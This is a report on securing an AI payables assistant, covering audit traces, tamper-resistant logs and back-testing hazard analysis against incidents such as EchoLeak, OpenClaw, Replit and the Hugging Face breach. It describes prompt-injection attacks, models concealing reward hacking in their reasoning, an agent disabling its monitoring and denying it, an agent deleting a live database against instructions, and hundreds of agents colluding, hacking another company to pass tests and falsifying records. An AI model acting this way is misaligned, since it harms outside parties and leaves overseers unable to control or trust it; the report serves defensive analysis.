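The payables firm needs evidence before it can call a hazard controlled, and much of that evidence comes from traces. A trace is the linked record of what an agent received, decided, called and changed in one run. T8, repudiation and untraceability, covers actions whose records are missing, incomplete or false. T8 rarely causes the first loss, but it limits what the staff and the analyst can find out afterwards.

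### How a missing trace keeps a hazard alive

In the control structure, T8 removes feedback. Suppose staff discover a wrong payment and get the money back. If no trace links the payment to a false note in the assistant's memory, the note stays there, and the supplier's next payment may go wrong too. The staff then take the unsafe action themselves by restarting the assistant while the cause is still present.

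T8 can cause a loss directly if the firm counts its run logs among the records in L3 (records corrupted or destroyed). An auditor who needs the logs would probably count them. The firm should decide whether to include them when it defines its losses.

In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions from the logs. This works only because the agent can edit the logs. In one of the T8 scenarios, which needs no attacker, systematic logging failures leave a regulated firm with incomplete audit trails, so it can't show whether its agent's decisions followed the rules.

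The scoring system's "agent untraceability" risk is slightly broader. OWASP defines it as being unable to determine the events, identities and authorisations that led to an agent's actions. Agents often borrow the permissions of whoever starts them, and one task can cross several systems whose logs share no identifier. In one scenario, attackers use a departed contractor's old access token to plant a backdoor, and the logs show only generic bot names. OWASP also describes log poisoning, in which an attacker misleads investigators by adding false, harmless-looking events to the logs.

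OWASP's worked example is a programming flaw that leaves logs missing or wrong across several copies of an agent. Its CVSS base score is 5.3, and the uplift for agents raises it to 8.3 (High). That score rates only the flaw itself, so the payables firm would learn more by counting the hazards that rely on the logs as evidence. If H1, H2 and H3 all do, one logging fault puts the evidence for all three in doubt.

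### When to close a hazard

A hazard log entry should meet four conditions before anyone marks it closed. The table applies them to H1, a payment that is ready to be sent to an account the supplier did not provide.

| Condition | What it requires for H1 | Effect of missing traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cause identified | An entry for each known causal scenario, such as a forged email, a false note or a mistyped number | Analysts can still list possible causes, but can't tell which one led to a real payment |
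| Control in place | Payment software that compares each account number with the verified details | None, because an administrator can inspect the software |
| Evidence that the control works | Test calls with wrong account numbers, and results from real payments | The tests remain, but the evidence from real use is gone |
| A way to notice failure | A daily comparison of payments sent with checks performed | Staff learn of a failure only from outside, for example from a supplier's complaint |

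Missing traces therefore affect the last condition most, and it is easy to overlook because nothing seems wrong when the firm closes the hazard. Suppose the firm installs the account check in January, tests it successfully and closes H1. In May, an administrator switches the check off for one urgent payment and forgets to switch it back on. H1 then stays closed while the check is off, unless the software records every check. With those records, the daily comparison shows 40 payments and no checks, and staff can reopen H1 the next morning.

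A change to the system can also reopen a closed hazard. OWASP recommends reassessing severity scores at scheduled reviews, when new attack patterns appear, and after material changes such as a new model, tool or memory store. The same triggers suit a hazard log. Analysts should also reassess a hazard after any incident in which it occurred, even if someone prevented the loss.

### The fields of a trace

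The false note in the memory poisoning example shows what a trace has to contain. On 3 March, the assistant saved a fraudster's account number (account C) from a forged email. It used the number for a payment on 17 March, and the money left on 31 March. Suppose the payment was 9,400 euros, the firm had no account check yet, and the real supplier called on 8 April to ask where its money was.

Without traces, the payment software shows only that the service account scheduled 9,400 euros to account C on 17 March. Staff can search the mailbox and the notes for account C's number, and may find both the forged email and the note if nobody has deleted them. They still can't tell whether the assistant used the note, the assistant read the email again, or a thief scheduled the payment with the service account's key, and each possibility calls for a different repair.

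With a full trace of the 17 March run, staff have nine fields to work with.

| Field | Value on 17 March | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A payables employee | An employee started the run |
| Agent identity | The payables assistant, with its model version and run number | The call came from the assistant, not from a thief with the key |
| Authority used | The service account, limit 20,000 euros | The payment was within the assistant's permissions |
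| Inputs with origin | An invoice from the supplier's usual address, showing the correct account | The invoice was genuine |
| Memory read | One note, saved in a run on 3 March | The assistant had a second source for the account number |
| Call | schedule_payment | The assistant requested a payment |
| Parameters | The supplier, account C, 9,400 euros | The account number matches the note and differs from the invoice |
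| Result | Accepted, with a payment number | The payment software did not object |
| Approval | A manager approved the invoice for 9,400 euros | Nobody approved account C |

The trace also needs the time of each event and a run number that every system copies into its own log. The investigation then takes three steps:

1. The parameters match the note, so staff look up the run that saved it.
2. The trace of that run on 3 March contains the forged email, its sender's address and the write_memory call.
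3. Staff search all traces for runs that read the note. Suppose they find two more payments to account C, one of which the bank has not yet sent. They cancel that payment and delete the note.

The third step may save more money than the first two, but it is impossible if the trace omits what the assistant read from memory. Without that field, staff could not see where account C came from. They might conclude that the model had invented the number, switch to another model and leave the note in place. Without the approval field, they might assume that the manager had approved the account as well as the amount.

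In its entry on tool misuse, OWASP suggests logging the time of each tool call, the tool, the parameters, the purpose and the agent that made the call. That is a reasonable minimum for spotting unusual calls. In this case, the log would have recorded a payment to account C but not where the number came from.

Traces should also include calls that the software refused. If the assistant had tried to pay account C on 16 March and the payment software had rejected the call, that rejection would have been the firm's first warning of the false note.

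Once staff have the explanation, the analyst reopens H1 and works out which closure condition failed. If the hazard log already listed a false note as a cause, the firm lacked a working control. If it didn't, the analysis missed a causal scenario, and the analyst should check other hazards for the same gap.

### What a year without failures proves

Suppose the firm has complete traces of 10,000 runs with one payment each, about a year's work, and a careful review finds no wrong payment. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is:

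(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of recorded runs.

| Records | 95% upper bound | Wrong payments in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 runs | 0.03% | 3 |
| A random 60% of runs | 0.05% | 5 |
| 60% of runs, with gaps that coincide with attacks | None from this method | Unknown |

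If the gaps are random, the 6,000 recorded runs are a fair sample of all the runs, and the firm loses only some precision. Gaps that coincide with attacks would bias the sample. For example, the logging software might drop the trace whenever an input is too long, and a forged email with a long attachment could exceed the limit. If 20 attacks succeeded and all of them fell into the gaps, the true failure rate would be 0.2%, four times the bound for random gaps, but the 6,000 recorded runs would show no failures.

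The firm can find the untraced payments by comparing the traces with the payment schedule, which lists every payment the software accepted. It should then check whether these payments have anything in common, such as a supplier, a time of day or a long input. It can also pick 300 of the 4,000 untraced payments at random and confirm the account numbers with the suppliers. If all 300 are correct, the upper bound on wrong account numbers among the untraced payments is about 1%, or 40 payments. This bound is much weaker than 0.03%, but it doesn't depend on why the traces are missing.

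Even the bound from complete records applies only to the past year's attacks and the model then in use.

### The agent's own account

Staff who find a wrong payment will probably ask the assistant why it made the payment. In a new run, the model's only record of the earlier run is the notes and logs that the software supplies. It can still write a fluent explanation, but this may be only a plausible guess.

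Reasoning that a model writes during the run is closer to the event, but it can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how their training tasks were scored. They exploited them on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

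An explanation can be false without any intention to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

These models are now old, and newer ones may report their reasoning more faithfully. But an attacker can also make an agent give a false account. Participants had to do this in most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. False accounts also occur outside tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

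Chen and colleagues still consider written reasoning a promising way to notice bad behaviour, though not enough to rule it out. An investigator can use it the same way. If the assistant's reasoning on 17 March mentions a note about a change of bank, staff can check the memory field to confirm it. They still have to check that field if the reasoning doesn't mention a note. The hazard log should never give "the assistant confirmed that it verified the account" as evidence that a control worked.

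### Logs that resist tampering

Traces are much weaker evidence if an attacker, an employee or the agent can change them unnoticed. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed and immutable logs. One common design uses hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the underlying data changes:

1. The logging software writes an entry that includes the hash of the previous entry.
2. It calculates the new entry's hash, which goes into the next entry.
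3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to a separate system that neither the assistant nor its administrator can change.

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. A skilled attacker could recalculate the hashes in every later entry, but the last hash would then differ from the copy on the separate system. The attacker could still rewrite or delete entries made since the last hourly copy, so a firm that makes larger payments might send copies more often.

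This design protects entries after the software has written them, but it can't reveal events that the software never logged or logged falsely. The software around the model should therefore write the trace, and the payment software should keep a separate list of the calls it receives, so that an attacker would have to alter both to hide a payment.

Other security tools are a poor substitute for the trace. According to Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026), network monitoring shows the same encrypted traffic whether an agent summarises a harmless file or reads a password file, and identity systems show only a token they have already issued. In the report's field test, four of five agents recorded the commands they had run and the output. Kovrr is a vendor and five agents are a small sample, but the one exception is a good reason for the payables firm to make a test payment and check that every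 field appears in the trace.

### The privacy cost

A full trace copies supplier emails, contract prices and bank details into another store, where an attacker could also find them. The people who can read the traces may also have no right to read the contracts. OWASP warns that traceability and privacy requirements may conflict directly as agents start to work with encrypted data.

The firm could keep only the origin and hash of each email. This exposes less data, but if someone later deletes the email, staff can't read what the assistant read. The firm could instead encrypt the full text with a separate key for each supplier, and delete the key when it has to erase that supplier's data. The text then becomes unreadable, but the chain of hashes stays intact because the software calculated it from the encrypted version.

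Short retention periods reduce exposure but can delete the evidence that matters most. In the example, 36 days passed between the forged email and the supplier's call, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the trace of the run that saved the note. A sensible rule is to keep each run's trace for at least as long as any note it created is kept, plus the time it might take to discover a wrong payment.

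### The Agent Control Standard and other proposals

In 2026, security firms and standards groups proposed several common formats for controlling and recording agents. The Agent Control Standard, launched on 27 May, is an open specification of the points where outside software can inspect an agent's next step. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard is meant to provide controls that firms can move between agent frameworks and enforce while the agent runs.

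The standard calls these points hooks. In the payables assistant, a hook could work as follows:

1. The assistant requests a schedule_payment call to account C.
2. The software around the model pauses the call and sends its details to separate policy software.
3. The policy software compares account C with the verified details and returns a verdict to allow, deny or modify the call.
4. The call goes ahead only if the verdict permits it, and the trace records the request and the verdict.

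The hook therefore supplies both a control and the evidence that the control worked. The standard has three parts. Instrument defines the hooks, Trace records events in extended versions of two existing formats (OpenTelemetry for software monitoring and OCSF for security events), and Inspect keeps a current list of the agent's components. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds that there are hooks for reading and writing memory, which would cover the field that mattered most on 17 March.

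A product that supports the Agent Control Standard won't necessarily produce useful traces. According to Fogel, whose employer helped found the standard, only a small core is mandatory, while recording, data lineage and signatures are optional layers. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which layers its product includes. The roadmap in one published copy of the standard's README leaves sample implementations for later versions. Neither the launch announcement nor Fogel reports a test of how many harmful calls the standard's hooks stop.

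The README also sets the goal of tracing every action back to the reasoning behind it. The studies of written reasoning suggest that the reasoning recorded in a trace is less trustworthy than the tool calls and their results.

The abbreviation "ACS" is ambiguous because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification. OWASP also hosts an Agent Observability Standard with a similar design. A hazard log should give the full name and version.

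Other proposals concentrate on signed records. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and may change or never become standards. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a signed format for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. A draft on compliance receipts requires a minimum retention period and at least one independent timestamp. IETF's *APS* (2026) links an agent's intent, the policy decision and the outcome, and records whose authority the agent used. Together, the drafts cover most of the nine fields. However, a signature proves only who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, so a signed record can still contain a false account number.

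### Reporting and logging duties

California and New York have incident-reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

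Neither law would normally apply to the payables firm, which uses a model but doesn't develop one. A wrong payment probably wouldn't qualify either. The law firm ZwillGen describes California's critical safety incidents as model behaviour that causes or seriously risks outcomes such as death or serious injury.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. An assistant that pays invoices probably falls outside both groups, but the firm should check again if it gives the assistant other work, such as screening job applicants.

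A firm harmed by another organisation's agent may depend on that organisation to tell it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of at least two months was far longer than either state's deadline, although it isn't clear that such a breach would count as a critical safety incident under those laws.

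For the payables firm, even 72 hours could be too slow, because a wrong payment might be scheduled to leave the next day. The firm's contract with the assistant's vendor should require notice within one working day of any incident that could affect payments, along with the relevant traces. The firm should promise its suppliers the same, since its traces may be the only way to tell which of the 1,200 received a harmful message or are still waiting to be paid.

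## Testing the analysis against documented compromises

The payables firm has had no serious incident, so it can't use its own traces to check whether its analysis would have predicted one. It can instead back-test the method on other organisations' incidents. An analyst who doesn't know the outcome applies the method to a system as it was before the compromise, then compares the findings with what happened.

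### How to run a back-test

The test needs two people, because someone has to hide the outcome.

1. A colleague picks a case with a first-hand report and describes the system as it was the day before: its tools, permissions and controls, and who could put text in front of the model. The description leaves out the attack and the loss.
2. The colleague writes down the real unsafe action, the loss and the path between them, and keeps this from the analyst.
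3. The analyst builds a crosswalk, using an edition of the catalogue that already existed on that day.
4. They compare the two, and score the loss, the unsafe action and the path separately.
5. They record how many unsafe actions the analyst listed.

The last step matters because a long list of unsafe actions will nearly always include the one that occurred. Finding it in a list of 12 is a better result than finding it in a list of 180, because a firm can realistically control all 12.

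The edition of the catalogue matters because some editions already describe the compromises used in the test. OWASP's version 1.1 includes the Amazon Q and Replit cases as scenarios, so finding them with that version shows very little about how well the analysis works. Testing the Top 10 on EchoLeak has the same problem, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP designed its entries in response to such incidents. If a language model helps with the analysis, a famous case may also be in its training data, so the colleague should choose a case that happened after the model was trained.

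A few successes are weak evidence. Even if the cases were a random sample of all compromises, which they never are, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level.

### Three grades of evidence

Published cases differ in how much actually happened, and the crosswalk should record the difference.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weakness demonstrated | Researchers made the attack work, and there are no known victims |
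| Attack attempted | Someone acted against real users, with no known loss |
| Loss suffered | Someone lost money, data or a working system, with or without an attacker |

These grades differ from the maturity values in ATLAS. MITRE's "realized" covers both attempts and losses, and it describes a technique rather than a case. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases involving OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's own computer and accounts without constant supervision. Researchers found or staged all four. MITRE marks two of the techniques, data theft through an agent's tools and compromise of its software supply chain, as realized because it counts their use outside these cases. An analyst who copied those labels could report losses that didn't occur in any of the four cases.

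### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered in January 2025. An attacker sent a Copilot user an email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email, collected confidential material from the user's files and put it into a web request. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the request went through a Microsoft Teams service, which Copilot's security rules allowed, and that the user didn't have to click anything.

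Suppose an analyst receives a description of Copilot from the month before. Anyone can email a user, Copilot can search the user's mail and files, and the software that displays its answers can load content from the web. The analyst would probably find the loss (confidential data disclosed) and the cause (an outsider's text that the model follows). The unsafe action is harder to find, because Copilot never called a tool for sending email. Its answer included a web address with confidential data in it, which other software then loaded.

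The payables analysis has this gap because its grid has a row for each of the six tools but none for the assistant's answers. If the payables program displays answers as web pages, an answer could send contract prices to a stranger, and the hourly limit on outgoing email would not prevent this. The firm should add a row for answers, extend H2 to cover data in any request to an outside address, and stop the program from loading outside content.

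EchoLeak also shows that a high severity score is not evidence of a loss. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two CVSS scores for the flaw, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the attack could affect systems beyond the flawed one and slightly damage the integrity of data, and the database assumed neither. The same record lists CISA's assessment of exploitation as "none". It also includes EPSS, a forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. This was still 7.2% in November 2026, 17 months after Microsoft announced the fix.

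Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Microsoft as saying that it dealt with the problem before it affected customers, so "weakness demonstrated" is the right grade. But the repair took five months, including an incomplete first attempt in April, and customers were exposed throughout.

The strength of "no known victims" as evidence depends on who could have detected an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a Gmail account. The stolen data left from the service's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring would necessarily have recorded anything. An employer's statement that it saw no attack would therefore be almost no evidence that none occurred. Microsoft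 was better placed to check for EchoLeak because it runs Copilot, although it also had a reason to reassure its customers.

### Supply chain entries and the Replit deletion

T17 concerns components that a developer builds into an agent. In describing ASI04, Sotiropoulos and colleagues emphasise components that an agent connects to while it runs. The controls differ because an administrator can check an update once, before installing it, but an agent that fetches new tools during a run needs a check each time it fetches one.

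The Amazon Q case is an attempted attack, because the destructive prompt reached users but didn't work as intended. The analysis should start with Amazon, rather than the agent, as the controller, because Amazon took the unsafe action when it published an update containing instructions that nobody at the company had approved.

For the payables firm, the equivalent unsafe action is "the administrator installs an update before anyone has checked it". The crosswalk's T17 row describes a possible consequence, supplier correspondence going to an outside address, but the control structure has no command for installing updates. A back-test would therefore score the loss as found and the unsafe action as missed. The firm should add the command and, as feedback for it, a list of what changed since the last version.

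In one of MITRE's OpenClaw cases, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and offered it on a public registry, where it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. MITRE notes that weaknesses in the registry's interface could create false trust in the skill. In a crosswalk, the download figure is better used as evidence that a high download count can't replace checking a skill than as a count of victims, because a download doesn't show that anyone ran the skill or lost anything.

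The Replit case fits T17 worst. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no changes. An analyst who trusted OWASP's supply chain label might check where each component came from. Every component would pass, because the case involved no attacker and no harmful component. T7's short description and ASI10 fit the case better.

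The STPA wording leads to a more useful control. The agent deleted records from the live database during a freeze its user had placed on all changes. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's login still allowed deletions. An instruction in the payables assistant's prompt can fail in the same way. If the firm freezes supplier records at the end of each month, it should withdraw the assistant's permission to call update_vendor for those days.

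The agent had said that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. An agent's opinion on whether an action is reversible is therefore no better evidence than its account of why it acted. The payables firm should try restoring a test record before it needs to restore a real one.

### Losses without a deceived model

The Salesloft Drift theft caused the widest loss of these cases. The attackers used the chatbot integration's stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems, which did not require deceiving a model.

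The customers' systems accepted the attackers' requests as if they came from the chatbot, which matches the crosswalk's row for T9, identity spoofing. The chatbot itself took no unsafe action. Cancelling the tokens stopped further theft, but nobody could take back what the attackers had already copied.

The payables analysis includes this scenario, but it assumes that a thief would take the service account's key from the firm. Salesloft's customers had given Salesloft access to their systems, and the attackers stole the credentials from Salesloft. If the assistant's vendor holds a copy of the service account's key, the vendor belongs in the control structure, and the administrator depends on the vendor to report a theft.

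Another OpenClaw case also began without deception. A researcher found hundreds of control pages open to the internet, and could read passwords from the agent's configuration and give it tasks through its chat page. The payables crosswalk limits direct plan injection to people who can give the assistant tasks, such as employees. This assumes that outsiders can't reach the chat page as the researcher did. The firm can test this by trying to open the page from a computer outside its network.

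In the third OpenClaw case, one click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's settings, including the one that requires user confirmation. Human approval is a weak control if it is a setting in the agent, because whoever takes over the agent can switch it off. The payables firm avoids this by requiring approval in the payment software.

The fourth case did involve prompt injection. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent, which let them send it new commands from a remote server. MITRE adds that OpenClaw stores web text, users' commands and the output of skills in one memory, without recording how far to trust each item or when it expires.

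### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

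METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, though no outsider had told them to. Many had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

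Hugging Face and OpenAI would analyse this event differently. For Hugging Face, it was an intrusion by an outside attacker. In OpenAI's analysis, the agents are controllers, and the unsafe action is running commands on another company's systems without its permission. The closest catalogue entries are T7 and ASI10. An analyst using STPA would also examine the staff who started the test. Today, it is easy to list the unsafe action "Staff start agents with reduced safeguards while a route to the internet exists", but it is hard to know how many analysts would have listed it in June.

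The breach exposes three weak points in the payables analysis.

OWASP's sixth question, about whether an agent relies on several interacting agents, is too narrow. OpenAI's agents weren't designed to rely on one another, so an analyst would have answered "No" and dropped T12, T13 and T14. It is safer to ask whether agents could interact. If the payables firm runs several copies of its assistant at once, each copy can read the notes the others save, so those three entries should go back into the crosswalk.

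The firm's four losses also mainly concern the firm itself and its suppliers' payments. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so a list of losses that omitted harm to outsiders would have failed the first comparison in the back-test. The managers' open question about phishing messages to 1,200 suppliers is therefore worth settling.

Nobody has tested what the assistant does with a task it can't complete. The firm could give it an approved invoice, due the same day, from a supplier with no verified account. The assistant should tell the staff. If it instead takes an account number from an old email, the firm will have found the problem without losing any money.

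METR's findings also matter for traces because some agents tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. The figures are approximate because METR's data missed a small part of the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### The six cases compared

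| Case | Grade | Closest entries | Unsafe action | Loss and scale | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Weakness demonstrated | T6, ASI01 | Copilot puts confidential data into a web request | None known | Nothing to undo |
| OpenClaw (four cases) | Weakness demonstrated | T1, T3, T17, ASI04 | The agent runs commands that its user did not request | None known; hundreds of open control pages | Nothing to undo |
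| Amazon Q | Attack attempted | T17, ASI04 | Amazon publishes an update with a destructive prompt in it | None known; the update reached thousands of developers | Nothing to undo |
| Salesloft Drift | Loss suffered | T9, ASI03 | None by the chatbot: customers' systems accept requests it never made | Data from over 700 organisations | No |
| Replit | Loss suffered | T7, ASI10 | The agent deletes a live database during a freeze | One customer's database | Yes |
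| Hugging Face | Loss suffered | T7, ASI10 | Agents run commands on another company's systems without permission | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Partly |

None of the three losses started with an outsider's prompt injection, so a firm using the most injection-resistant model available could still suffer any of them. Injection does cause some losses, including the theft from the Grok wallet in May 2026. The six cases were chosen for their variety, so they can't show how common any cause is.

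The last column supports rating reversibility separately from reach. Replit's user recovered a whole deleted database, but Salesloft's customers couldn't make any of their exposed records secret again.

### The data behind OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP drew on far more than six cases for its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, when it compared practitioners' votes with incident records for the first time. On the list's own page, OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". ReversingLabs, citing OWASP's Steve Wilson, puts the number at 7,714, taken from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of these incidents (86%), which account for a quarter of the ranking's weight.

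OWASP ranked prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says the incident count understates the risk because companies work hard to stop injection, so few clean examples reach a public database.

This is plausible, but the count would also be low if injection were rare, and the same argument could justify concern about any risk that practitioners already fear. Figures on blocked attempts would help separate the two explanations. The way incidents are classified may also lower the count. If an injected email makes an agent leak a contract, the public record may describe only the leak, and a classifier would then count it as disclosure of sensitive information.

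The weighting could decide such a case. Suppose practitioners score prompt injection at 10 and another risk at 6, while the scores based on recorded incidents are 0 and 10. Prompt injection leads 7.5 to 7.0 if incidents carry a quarter of the weight, but trails 6.7 to 7.3 if they carry a third. This invented example shows why an analyst shouldn't read much into a difference of one place in the ranking.

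The votes and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP. This risk, in which agents have more tools, permissions or freedom than they need, rose from sixth place to third. Invicti, a security vendor, says misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote.

Invicti also reports that improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth place to tenth. That entry now explicitly covers software that automatically loads content from a model's answer, which is how data left Copilot in EchoLeak. A team that checked only the top five entries would miss the gap that the EchoLeak back-test found in the payables grid.

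"Incident" is also a loose term here. A vulnerability database records flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victim. A stolen token might never be listed, because it isn't a software flaw. The payables firm therefore can't use the 6,639 records to work out how often companies lose money.

OWASP's round-up of incidents from early 2026 is easier to use for back-tests because it describes cases individually. Claw Times reports that the round-up covers eight incidents between 1 January and 11 April and links each one to both of OWASP's Top 10 lists. Not all of them are suitable. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, for instance, attackers used Claude to help break in. That is a reason to improve ordinary security, but it can't be used to test an analysis of an agent that the victim was running.

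### Reporting bias and hindsight

Public cases are a skewed sample and can hide which losses are common. Suppose 200 companies leak data through an agent and 20 pay a fraudster. If 5% of the leaks and half of the payments become public, the public record contains ten of each, and an analyst would conclude that they are equally common. Disclosure can also come late, as with the Medicare breach.

The payables firm can partly correct for this by using its own near misses, such as payments that the software refused or a clerk stopped. These will never appear in a public database, but they come from the system being analysed, and the firm knows how many there were.

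Hindsight is a problem even with a well-documented case. People who know how an event ended tend to see it as more predictable than it was, and the colleague who writes the system description knows what happened. For example, mentioning that Copilot's display can load web content gives the analyst a strong hint. One remedy is to take the description from documents published before the incident. Another is to have the colleague also describe two or three systems with no known incident, so that the analyst can't assume there is something to find.

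The account of an event can also change after the test. The Hugging Face breach went through several versions in six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Effect on a crosswalk row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous agent system broke in, running on an unknown model | An attack by an outsider |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's and were looking for test solutions | An unsafe action by the operator's own agents |
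| 28 July | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services | A wider loss |
| 26 August | About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored | Entries on several agents become relevant |

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had assumed one or two agents were involved. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further corrections, which concern the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties.

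An analyst who ran the back-test on 17 July would have marked "outside attacker" as the right answer and scored a finding of runaway agents as wrong. The crosswalk should therefore give the date of the report behind each case, just as it gives the edition of each catalogue. When a fuller report appears, the analyst should rescore the original findings without adding new ones, because any additions would come from hindsight.
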